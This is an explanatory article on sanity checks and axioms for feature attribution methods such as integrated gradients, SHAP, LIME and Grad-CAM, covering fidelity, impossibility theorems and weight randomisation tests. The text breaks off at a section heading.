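# Sanity checks for feature attribution explanations, with and without access to the model's internals

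## Feature attribution and what it means to check it

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a score for how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email or the columns of a table. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. Engineers use attributions to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan influenced a suggested diagnosis. But nothing guarantees that the calculation behind the scores has much to do with the model, so researchers have built sanity checks, which are pass-or-fail tests of properties that any acceptable explanation must have.

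*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a model F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to a baseline input that represents the absence of features. For image models, the baseline is often a black image. "Contribution" has more than one reasonable meaning, even for a very simple model.

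A bank might score loan applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in the job, in suitable units. An applicant with income 4, debt 1 and 2 years in the job scores 8 − 3 + 2 = 7. The average applicant has income 3, debt 2 and 2 years in the job, and scores 2.

| Reading of "contribution" | Income | Debt | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | −3 | 1 | no meaning |
| Coefficient × value | 8 | −3 | 2 | 7, the score |
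| Coefficient × (value − average) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5, the lead over the average |

All three rows are correct. Debt counts against the applicant in the first two and in the applicant's favour in the third, because this applicant owes less than most. Someone who saw only the second and third rows, without knowing how each was computed, might well conclude that one was wrong.

### The methods under test

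In a neural network the coefficients change from one input to the next, and the methods differ mainly in how they cope with that. Write S_c(x) for the score that a network gives to class c on input x. The gradient method takes the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},$$

which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would move the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* is an early source of such maps, published in 2013. On the loan formula the method returns the first row of the table.

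Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $x \odot \partial S_c/\partial x$, and returns the second row. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The multiplication also gives any feature with the value 0 an attribution of 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball's pixels receive no attribution, however well the network recognises the ball.

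Both methods also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and multiplies by the distance:

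$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The longer label "additive completeness" distinguishes this property from other senses of the word, such as an explanation that leaves nothing out. With the average applicant as baseline, the method gives the scores in the third row of the loan table.

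SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps look like static. It adds random noise to the input n times and averages the n maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}E_{\text{grad}}(x+g_j),\qquad g_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass that computes a gradient. The ordinary pass sets the signal to zero at every ReLU unit whose forward input was negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also set it to zero wherever the signal itself is negative. The pictures are much sharper, but they point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

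Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works higher up in a convolutional network, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values:

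$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{CAM}}=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr).$$

In VGG and AlexNet, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so the map is coarse. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this map and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back from layer to layer while keeping the total constant. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, unit k passes to each unit i below it a share in proportion to what i supplied:

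$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hk}},$$

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight of the connection. If k holds relevance 6 and received inputs of 4 and −1, the two units below get 8 and −2. Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints, so several different rules count as LRP.

The last two methods can do without the network's internals. LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random words or image patches, and records the model's output f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a simple linear model g to those outputs, with more weight π on copies close to the original:

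$$\min_g\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the copy are still present. The coefficients of g are the scores, and a cap on how many may differ from zero keeps the list short.

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let f_S(x) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and N the set of all features. The score of feature i is then

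$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-f_S(x)\bigr).$$

Feature i's attribution is the change in expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. For the loan formula, this again gives the third row if the features are independent. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions approximate this average.

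SHAP and integrated gradients can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature one half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". People testing large networks can rarely compare an attribution map with a known correct one, since even a function this simple has no agreed correct attribution.

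### Why looking at the map is not enough

An attribution map depends on both the model and the explanation method, so the obvious test, looking at the map, can't show which one is at fault. A map that highlights the carpet instead of the dog in a picture of a dog seems wrong, but the model may have relied on the carpet, or the method may have misrepresented what the model relied on.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the fault lay in the model, not the explanation. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME then gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The scores were correct, though a reader could easily have blamed LIME for them. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged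 to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to rely on an accident of the data.

Attributions to pixels are harder to check than attributions to words, which can be checked by counting. Smilkov and colleagues could not tell in advance whether the scattered bright dots in gradient maps reflect something the network uses or a weakness of the raw gradient. They gradually changed an image, by a total amount too small for a person to see, and the derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated sharply even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Meaningless local fluctuations are therefore a likely source of the dots, but the dots could still reflect something the network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded more generally that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to distinguish between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and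 artefacts of altering the data.

A map can look plausible without reflecting how the model works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use the model, can produce strikingly similar pictures. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the four combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty explanation. Judging by plausibility leads a viewer to the right conclusion only when both are sound.

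The trouble comes from confusing two properties. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how well it matches what people expect. LIME's list of header words had high fidelity but low plausibility, while an edge detector's neat outline of a bird has high plausibility but low fidelity. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, warning that an explanation can make sense to humans without being true to the model. Most of the checks that matter here test fidelity, because people already judge plausibility by eye, perhaps too generously.

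### Sanity checks and evaluation metrics

A sanity check tests a necessary condition, so it needs no correct map to compare with. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this condition as one that any explanation method should satisfy, even the most naive. Adebayo and colleagues frame the check in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave the explanation the same. If a method's output stays the same under a change that matters for the task, the user can reject the method for that task. But passing the check does not show that a method works. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator, and drew a heatmap from the numbers, would react strongly to any change in the weights even though its heatmap explained nothing.

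Unlike a pass-or-fail check, an evaluation metric gives a graded score for comparing or ranking explanations. Deletion, the best-known example, masks an image's pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and averages the class score over the steps. A lower average is better because it means that the class score fell quickly. Gevaert and colleagues masked at most 15% of the pixels in their version. They left Adebayo and colleagues' test of randomised weights out of their benchmark because it gives a pass or fail rather than a quality score. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between axioms, which a method either satisfies or does not, and metrics, which also measure by how much.

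The distinction between checks and metrics is less firm in practice. Adebayo and colleagues compute similarity scores, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), to decide whether a map has changed, so their check also relies on a number. Anyone can turn a metric into a check by choosing a threshold, although Dembinsky and colleagues find that few metrics come with a clear one. The two differ in use, since researchers reject methods with a check and then rank the remaining ones with a metric.

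### Two senses of "model-specific"

The literature classifies explanation methods as "model-agnostic" or "model-specific". Ribeiro and colleagues call an explainer model-agnostic if it treats the model as a black box. LIME is model-agnostic, whereas the gradient methods, Grad-CAM and LRP are model-specific because they need access to the network's internals. Lundberg and Lee describe both a model-agnostic version of SHAP, Kernel SHAP, and a model-specific one, Deep SHAP, which uses the layers of a neural network.

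Checks, like attribution methods, can be model-specific or model-agnostic. A model-specific check reads or changes the model's weights, gradients or activations, while a model-agnostic check needs only inputs, outputs and explanations. Either kind of check can be applied to either kind of method.

| | Model-agnostic check | Model-specific check |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific method, e.g. integrated gradients | Mask the highest-scoring pixels and record how far the class score falls | Replace the learned weights with random ones, recompute the map and compare |
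| Model-agnostic method, e.g. LIME | Run LIME again on the same email with new random samples and compare the lists | Replace the classifier's weights with random ones, run LIME again and compare |

Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests on gradient-based methods but state that the methodology applies to any explanation approach, which is what the lower right cell requires. (Gevaert and colleagues have yet another use of the term: for them a "model-specific" attribution is one that describes a particular trained model, as opposed to the data.)

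Of the 13 metrics that Gevaert and colleagues compare, 11 can be computed from a finished map, while the other two require running the attribution method again. Rerunning a gradient method requires access to the network's internals, even when the check itself does not. An outside auditor who can only query a model could therefore test a supplied saliency map by deletion, but would need the owner's help to test whether the map stays stable under small changes to the image.

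### How much access a test needs

Dembinsky and colleagues offer the most detailed scale of access, with five levels based on how much a test depends on the model and data or interferes with them. They collected 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations automatically, in a search that ended in January 2025, and sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. They use "metric" broadly, so the groups include sanity checks. Of the 41 groups, 25 concern feature attributions.

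| Level | What the tester does | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Examines the explanation and the raw input, without the model | 13 | Measure the size of the explanation |
| II | Also observes the model's outputs or internal activations | 13 | Change the explanation method's settings and compare |
| III | Changes the input and watches the output or the explanation | 7 | Remove the highest-scoring features |
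| IV | Changes the model | 6 | Randomise the weights |
| V | Uses specially built data or models | 2 | Plant a feature that is known to decide the answer |

The number of groups at a level is a poor guide to how much work has been done there. Level V has only two groups, but one of them, evaluation on data with a known answer, draws on 119 papers, more than any other group. Weight randomisation draws on only five, but it may still be widely used, because the review counts papers that propose a test or a variant of it, not papers that use one.

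The levels also do not correspond exactly to the division into model-agnostic and model-specific checks. Level II includes tests that use only outputs as well as tests that use activations. Level IV includes both weight randomisation, which requires access to change the network's weights, and tests that retrain the model, for instance on data with shuffled labels. Retraining tests fall between the two kinds of check because they can be run without access to the network's internals but need the data, code and computing time to train a second model. A customer who uses a model through a web service has neither kind of access, while a company that buys its training as a service may be able to order a retrained model without seeing the weights.

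The scale does not treat input type separately, because Dembinsky and colleagues find that most metrics do not depend on the data format. Gevaert and colleagues' benchmark supports this fairly well, since nine of its 13 metrics work on any data. The other four need images because they cut a picture into segments or paste a patch into it. Input type mainly affects how a tester carries out a test. LIME removes a word by setting its count to zero, which still leaves a possible text, but it removes part of a photograph by painting the patch grey, which may give the model a picture unlike any in its training data.

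## Properties that a sound attribution should have

There is seldom a correct map to compare an attribution with, so several researchers have instead listed properties, often called axioms, that any reasonable attribution should have, and checked which methods have them. Much of the mathematics comes from economics, which uses it to divide the cost of a shared project among the participants.

Sundararajan and colleagues state six such properties. In the table, F and G are models, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and aᵢ(F) is the score of feature i.

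| Property | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then aᵢ(F) ≠ 0 | A change that moved the output gets some credit |
| Dummy | If F does not depend on feature i, then aᵢ(F) = 0 | An unused feature scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | If F(z) = G(z) for every z, then aᵢ(F) = aᵢ(G) for every i | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores |
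| Linearity | aᵢ(αF + βG) = α aᵢ(F) + β aᵢ(G) | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the scores |
| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and in x′, then aᵢ(F) = aⱼ(F) | Interchangeable features score alike |
| Additive completeness | Σᵢ aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) | The scores add up to the change in output |

Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that without the dummy property, someone could manipulate an explanation by adding inputs that the model ignores. Without implementation invariance, two models that compute the same function could receive different scores merely because training gave them different weights. Additive completeness matters most when the output is a quantity in its own right, such as an insurance premium estimated from credit data,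 which is an example Sundararajan and colleagues give.

### Checking the axioms by hand

The gradient method fails sensitivity on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section, where it attributes 0 to x even though the output rises by 1. Integrated gradients attributes 1. Additive completeness guarantees sensitivity for any method that, like integrated gradients, gives zero to features that equal their baseline value, because the one changed feature must then receive the whole difference in output. LIME doesn't guarantee sensitivity, since all its altered copies of the input may fall on the flat part of the function.

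Sensitivity is a weak requirement, though, because any nonzero attribution satisfies it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, uses the smoother curve 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the output is 0.993 higher than at x = 0, but the gradient is only 0.034. The gradient satisfies the axiom in this example, but a reader would still conclude that the feature hardly matters.

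For additive completeness, take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other one, so gradient times input gives

$$(1\cdot 1,\ 1\cdot 1)=(1,1),$$

which sums to 2, twice the change in output. Each feature has received credit for the whole product. Integrated gradients follows the line (α, α) from the baseline to the input, where each derivative equals α, and gives

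$$\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$$

for each feature, which sums to 1. Sarpong and Commey then move the baseline to (1, 0). The scores become (0, 1), because only the second feature has changed, and they still sum to the change in output.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use, 20 steps give each feature 0.525 in the product example, for a total of 1.05. They advise developers to compare the total with the actual change in output and add steps if the two differ, so additive completeness, a theorem about the method, is also an easy check on the code. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%.

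Implementation invariance takes two networks to test. Sundararajan and colleagues use

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks could differ in output only when x₁ is below 1, but both output 0 there, so they are the same function. At the input (3, 1) both output 1. The basic LRP rule divides that 1 in proportion to what each branch supplied. The branches supply 3 and −1 in f, which gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5, and 2 and −1 in g, which gives scores of 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the layers, also gives different scores for f and g. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also states that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different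 scores to networks that compute the same function, and adds that SmoothGrad and SHAP do not.

Guided backpropagation also fails on the network f. With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the backward signal reaching ReLU(x₂) is −1, and guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero. It therefore violates sensitivity by giving x₂ a score of 0 even though changing x₂ halved the output.

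### Two "unique" methods

Some sets of axioms are satisfied by only one attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the cost-sharing literature to show that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and additive completeness. Path methods add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients, which uses the straight path, is the only single-path method that also satisfies symmetry.

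Lundberg and Lee reach a different winner from three other properties. They consider explanations of the form φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Local accuracy means that φ₀ and the scores add up to the model's output. It is additive completeness with φ₀, the output when no feature is known, in the place of the baseline output. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency concerns a change of model. Let Δᵢ(S) be what feature i adds to the old model's output when the features in the set S are already present, and mark the new model's quantities with a star. Then

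$$\Delta_i^{*}(S)\ge\Delta_i(S)\ \text{ for every } S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\phi_i^{*}\ge\phi_i.$$

So if a bank changes its model and income then adds at least as much as before alongside every combination of the other columns, income's score must not fall. Only the Shapley value has all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this result and spells out its conditions. Exactly one such explanation exists for a given model, input and rule for simplifying the input.

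Both results are correct because each fixes part of the answer in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider only single paths. If averages over several paths are allowed, other methods also satisfy all their axioms, including the Shapley value, which averages over every path that switches the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee take as given what the model outputs when a feature is absent. SHAP uses the expected output given the known features, so a feature that the model ignores can receive a score because it is correlated with one that the model uses (later work calls this being "true to the data" as opposed to "true to the model"). A uniqueness theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer a method only for someone who already accepts its assumptions.

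### A useless map that satisfies most of the axioms

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that useless methods can satisfy the axioms. Their example gives every pixel the same score. If that score is the change in output divided by the number of pixels, the map satisfies five of the six properties in the table above, failing only dummy. Dividing the change equally among only the features that the model uses satisfies dummy but violates linearity. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), this version gives 2 and 2, whereas scoring each term separately and adding the results gives 1 and 3.

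| Method | Sensitivity | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry | Additive completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal share for every feature | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal share for every used feature | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

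Both equal-share maps satisfy more axioms than the gradient does. But an image network usually uses every pixel to some extent, so both maps would give every pixel the same credit and appear as a flat grey rectangle. Additive completeness constrains only the total credit, and most of the other properties rule out particular mistakes but do little to determine which features should get the credit.

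An attribution map should depend on the model's weights, so that a network with different behaviour gets a different map. It should also depend on the class it explains, so that the map for "desk" differs from the map for "desktop computer" if the network uses different parts of the picture for each. Dependence on the weights is compatible with implementation invariance if the weights affect the map only through the function the network computes.

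Additive completeness makes attributions depend somewhat on both the network and the class, because if two networks, or two classes, show a different change in output, their scores must have different sums. The difference may not be visible, since people usually rescale maps for display. Tomsett and colleagues, for instance, divide each map by its largest absolute value, which would make all maps that split a positive total equally among the features identical.

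Soundness also cannot require that any two different functions get different scores, because an attribution has one number per feature and infinitely many functions share the same list of numbers. It is more useful to test whether the attribution changes enough when the model changes in a way that matters, which takes an experiment with a threshold for "enough". Sarpong and Commey therefore keep separate tables for the axioms that follow from each method's formula and for published results of randomisation tests, which depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

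Fidelity is one of the properties that need testing. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish it from axioms, only estimate it for a given method, model and dataset. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the empirical tests, but they too judged attributions by eye. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* criticises them for writing that integrated gradients was "better at reflecting distinctive features of the input image". That is a judgement of plausibility, and the textbook gives it as an example of confirmation bias.

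### Narrower meanings of "sound" and "complete"

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* uses "soundness" as a synonym for fidelity. Elsewhere the word has more specific meanings and is usually paired with "completeness", in a sense unrelated to what the attributions sum to.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, take both words from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can prove no false one. They treat a saliency map as a proof of the statement "the network gives this picture label a", and the network's probability f(x, a) as the degree to which the statement is true. To mark the proof, they keep the map's highest-scoring pixels, paint the rest grey and record the probability of a. The average over all possible numbers of kept pixels is g. The method is then α-complete and β-sound on that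 picture and label if

$$g\ \ge\ \alpha f(x,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g\ \le\ \tfrac1\beta f(x,a),$$

with both α and β ideally close to 1.

In one of their examples, the network labels a photograph "desk" with probability 0.67. A map from their own method reaches g = 0.65, a completeness score of 0.65/0.67, or 0.97. A map from an earlier method reaches only 0.43 and scores 0.64. A variant of their method with less smoothing reaches 0.70, so it is fully complete. Its soundness is slightly lower, at 0.67/0.70, or about 0.96, because the selected pixels give "desk" a higher probability than the whole photograph does.

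Soundness matters more for the wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues took a picture of a bird that their network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.99, and to which it gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. They then searched for a mask that would support "frog". When the network saw only the pixels this mask kept, the average probability of "frog" rose to 0.71. The corresponding figure for the "bird" mask was 0.90, so testing only the winning label would not have revealed the problem. The positions of the greyed-out pixels can carry a signal that a search procedure can exploit. Gupta and colleagues therefore require a map for every label, or at least for every label with a non-negligible probability, and score a method by its worst label. They also found that smoothing the masks, which others had justified because the results look natural to people, improves soundness.

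This completeness depends only on a map's ranking of the pixels, so multiplying all the scores by ten would leave it unchanged but break additive completeness.

Jia and colleagues define soundness using a graph of the model's computation steps, rather than scores. They cut the graph in two, with all the inputs on one side and the output on the other. The values that cross the cut are a sound explanation because they alone determine the output. In their example, one network reads a patient's health records and reports a few findings, such as abdominal pain or abnormal laboratory results, and a second network calculates the risk of pancreatic cancer from those findings alone. The findings are a sound explanation of the risk score, but they may still be wrong about the patient because they are themselves predictions.

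An explanation can meet this definition and still be useless. A cut right after the inputs makes the whole health record a sound explanation, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree with thousands of variables is sound but hardly satisfactory. To make the cut small enough to read, they trained networks to predict cancer 6 to 18 months ahead using health records from nearly 60 American organisations, then discarded most of the features and retrained on the rest. AUC measures how well a model separates patients who develop the cancer from those who do not, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

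| Cancer | Features before | AUC before | Features after | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 5,427 | 0.834 | 83 | 0.826 |
| Liver | 5,610 | 0.926 | 86 | 0.922 |

The selected features include known risk factors such as pancreatitis and cirrhosis, which Jia and colleagues say gave clinicians more confidence. That agreement again concerns plausibility. The guarantee holds because the final network never sees the other features. But it covers only the retrained network, not the original one, and it does not show how much any of the 83 features counted for a particular patient.

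*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) uses "completeness" and "soundness" in yet another way, as the two parts of fidelity. It states that feature attributions are never complete because they only partly explain the model, and it lists the additive completeness test as one way to assess soundness.

| Work | "Complete" | "Sound" |
|---|---|---|
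| Sundararajan and colleagues | The scores sum to the change in output | not used |
| Gupta and colleagues | The pixels chosen for a likely label keep its probability high | The pixels chosen for an unlikely label do not raise its probability |
| Jia and colleagues | The scores sum to the change in output | The output depends on nothing beyond what the explanation shows |
| *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* | The explanation covers the whole model | The explanation is correct as far as it goes |

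### Properties that cannot hold together

Jia and colleagues add baseline invariance to the familiar list of properties. If the model gives the same output for two baselines, the features should have the same order of importance with either one. A black image and a white one seem equally reasonable ways to represent "nothing there". Jia and colleagues prove that no attribution method satisfies dummy, linearity for sums of models, additive completeness and baseline invariance all at once, and they turned away from scores for this reason.

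The counterexample is the function F = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 0), where the output is 1. The baselines (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both give an output of 0. Any method with the other three properties must return (2, −1) for the first baseline and (0, 1) for the second, so the more important feature changes from x₁ to x₂.

The theorem still allows any three of the four. The plain gradient uses no baseline, so it keeps baseline invariance and gives up additive completeness. Integrated gradients does the reverse. Jia and colleagues conclude that researchers should abandon attribution scores for black-box models, but the proof supports equally well the milder conclusion that different baselines answer different questions. Asking why an applicant's score is higher than the average applicant's is different from asking why it is higher than a bankrupt applicant's, and nobody should expect one ranking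 to answer both. Sarpong and Commey take this view, and fault dependence on the baseline only when a researcher does not state the baseline or presents the result as if it did not depend on one.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents a result that is harder to dismiss, about what a user can learn from a score about the model's behaviour near the input. For example, a user may want to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan, or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all. People routinely answer such questions from SHAP values. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

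A single feature is enough to see the problem. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

$$f_0(x)=x,\qquad f_1(x)=\begin{cases}3x & x\le 0.5\\ 2-x & x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so additive completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But near the input f₀ rises and f₁ falls, so a user who takes the positive score to mean that increasing the input raises the output is right only about f₀. The gradient distinguishes the two functions because it is 1 for f₀ and −1 for f₁.

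The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model within some distance of the input, and applies any rule whatever to the scores. Call the rule's worst-case rates of correct verdicts on models with each behaviour p₀ and p₁. Then for every method that is additively complete and linear (here in the sense that, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score comes from its own function),

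$$p_0\le 1-p_1.$$

A coin toss already achieves equality. The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to add one or two linear pieces outside that neighbourhood, as ordinary ReLU networks can. Under these assumptions, one can always build two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but receive the same score.

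Worst-case results may not apply to networks produced by ordinary training, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test examples, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with what the attribution scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is the least damaging to these methods, because the features were single pixels and few people use a heatmap to learn what one pixel does.

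Summaries of this work often go too far. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, whereas the theorem concerns only complete and linear methods and questions about nearby changes. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves list what remains possible:

- For a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients answer these questions correctly.
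- For a sufficiently small change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature.
- For larger changes, the user can query the model repeatedly.

The last option needs no access to the model's internals. If the output can change by at most L times the change in the input, then n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

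With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries, which is practical for testing one specific suspicion about one image but not for a general search.

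*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they largely duplicate each other, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof is machine-checked and uses the "Rashomon property", the existence of equally good models that rely on different features. "Complete" does not mean additive completeness here, because a ranking has no sum.

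### What to report with an attribution

These results make a heatmap hard to interpret on its own, because the same model and input can give several correct maps. Sarpong and Commey address this problem with a checklist of ten things that a study should state.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data and the exact output explained, such as a class score or a probability |
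| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores were rescaled or smoothed for display |
| R3 | The baseline |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method alters the input |
| R5 | The path, or the way of sampling combinations of features |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies in this set-up and which it does not |
| R7 | The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining error |
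| R8 | The result of at least one test with randomised weights or shuffled labels |
| R9 | At least one measure of fidelity and one of stability |
| R10 | The known weaknesses that apply, such as correlated features |

The list is a proposal, not an adopted standard, and under it authors would report results without having to pass any test. Completing item R6 takes more care than copying from a published table, because published tables can contain errors. Sarpong and Commey's table of axioms marks the plain gradient as failing symmetry, although two interchangeable features with equal values always have equal derivatives. Elsewhere they cite the gradient as satisfying sensitivity, but their table contradicts this, and the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat for x > 1, is a counterexample.

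The first seven items are most useful when two methods disagree, as they often do. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking first whether both methods explain the same output with the same features, then whether they use the same baseline and notion of absence, and then how large the approximation error is. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), these checks would show that the disagreement between (½, ½) and (0, 1) comes from the baseline rather than from a fault in the methods or the model.

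## Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues designed the weight randomisation test, which many papers call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), to check whether an attribution map depends on a network's learned weights. The tester computes the attribution map for an input, replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers, computes the map again for the same input and class, and measures how similar the two maps are. If they are still similar, the map cannot depend much on the replaced weights, and the attribution method fails the test.

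The gradient of a linear model passes the test trivially, because its map is the list of weights. For the bank's loan formula the map is (2, −3, 1), and any new coefficients would become the new map. The result is less predictable for deep networks, so it has to be found by experiment.

### Replacing the weights

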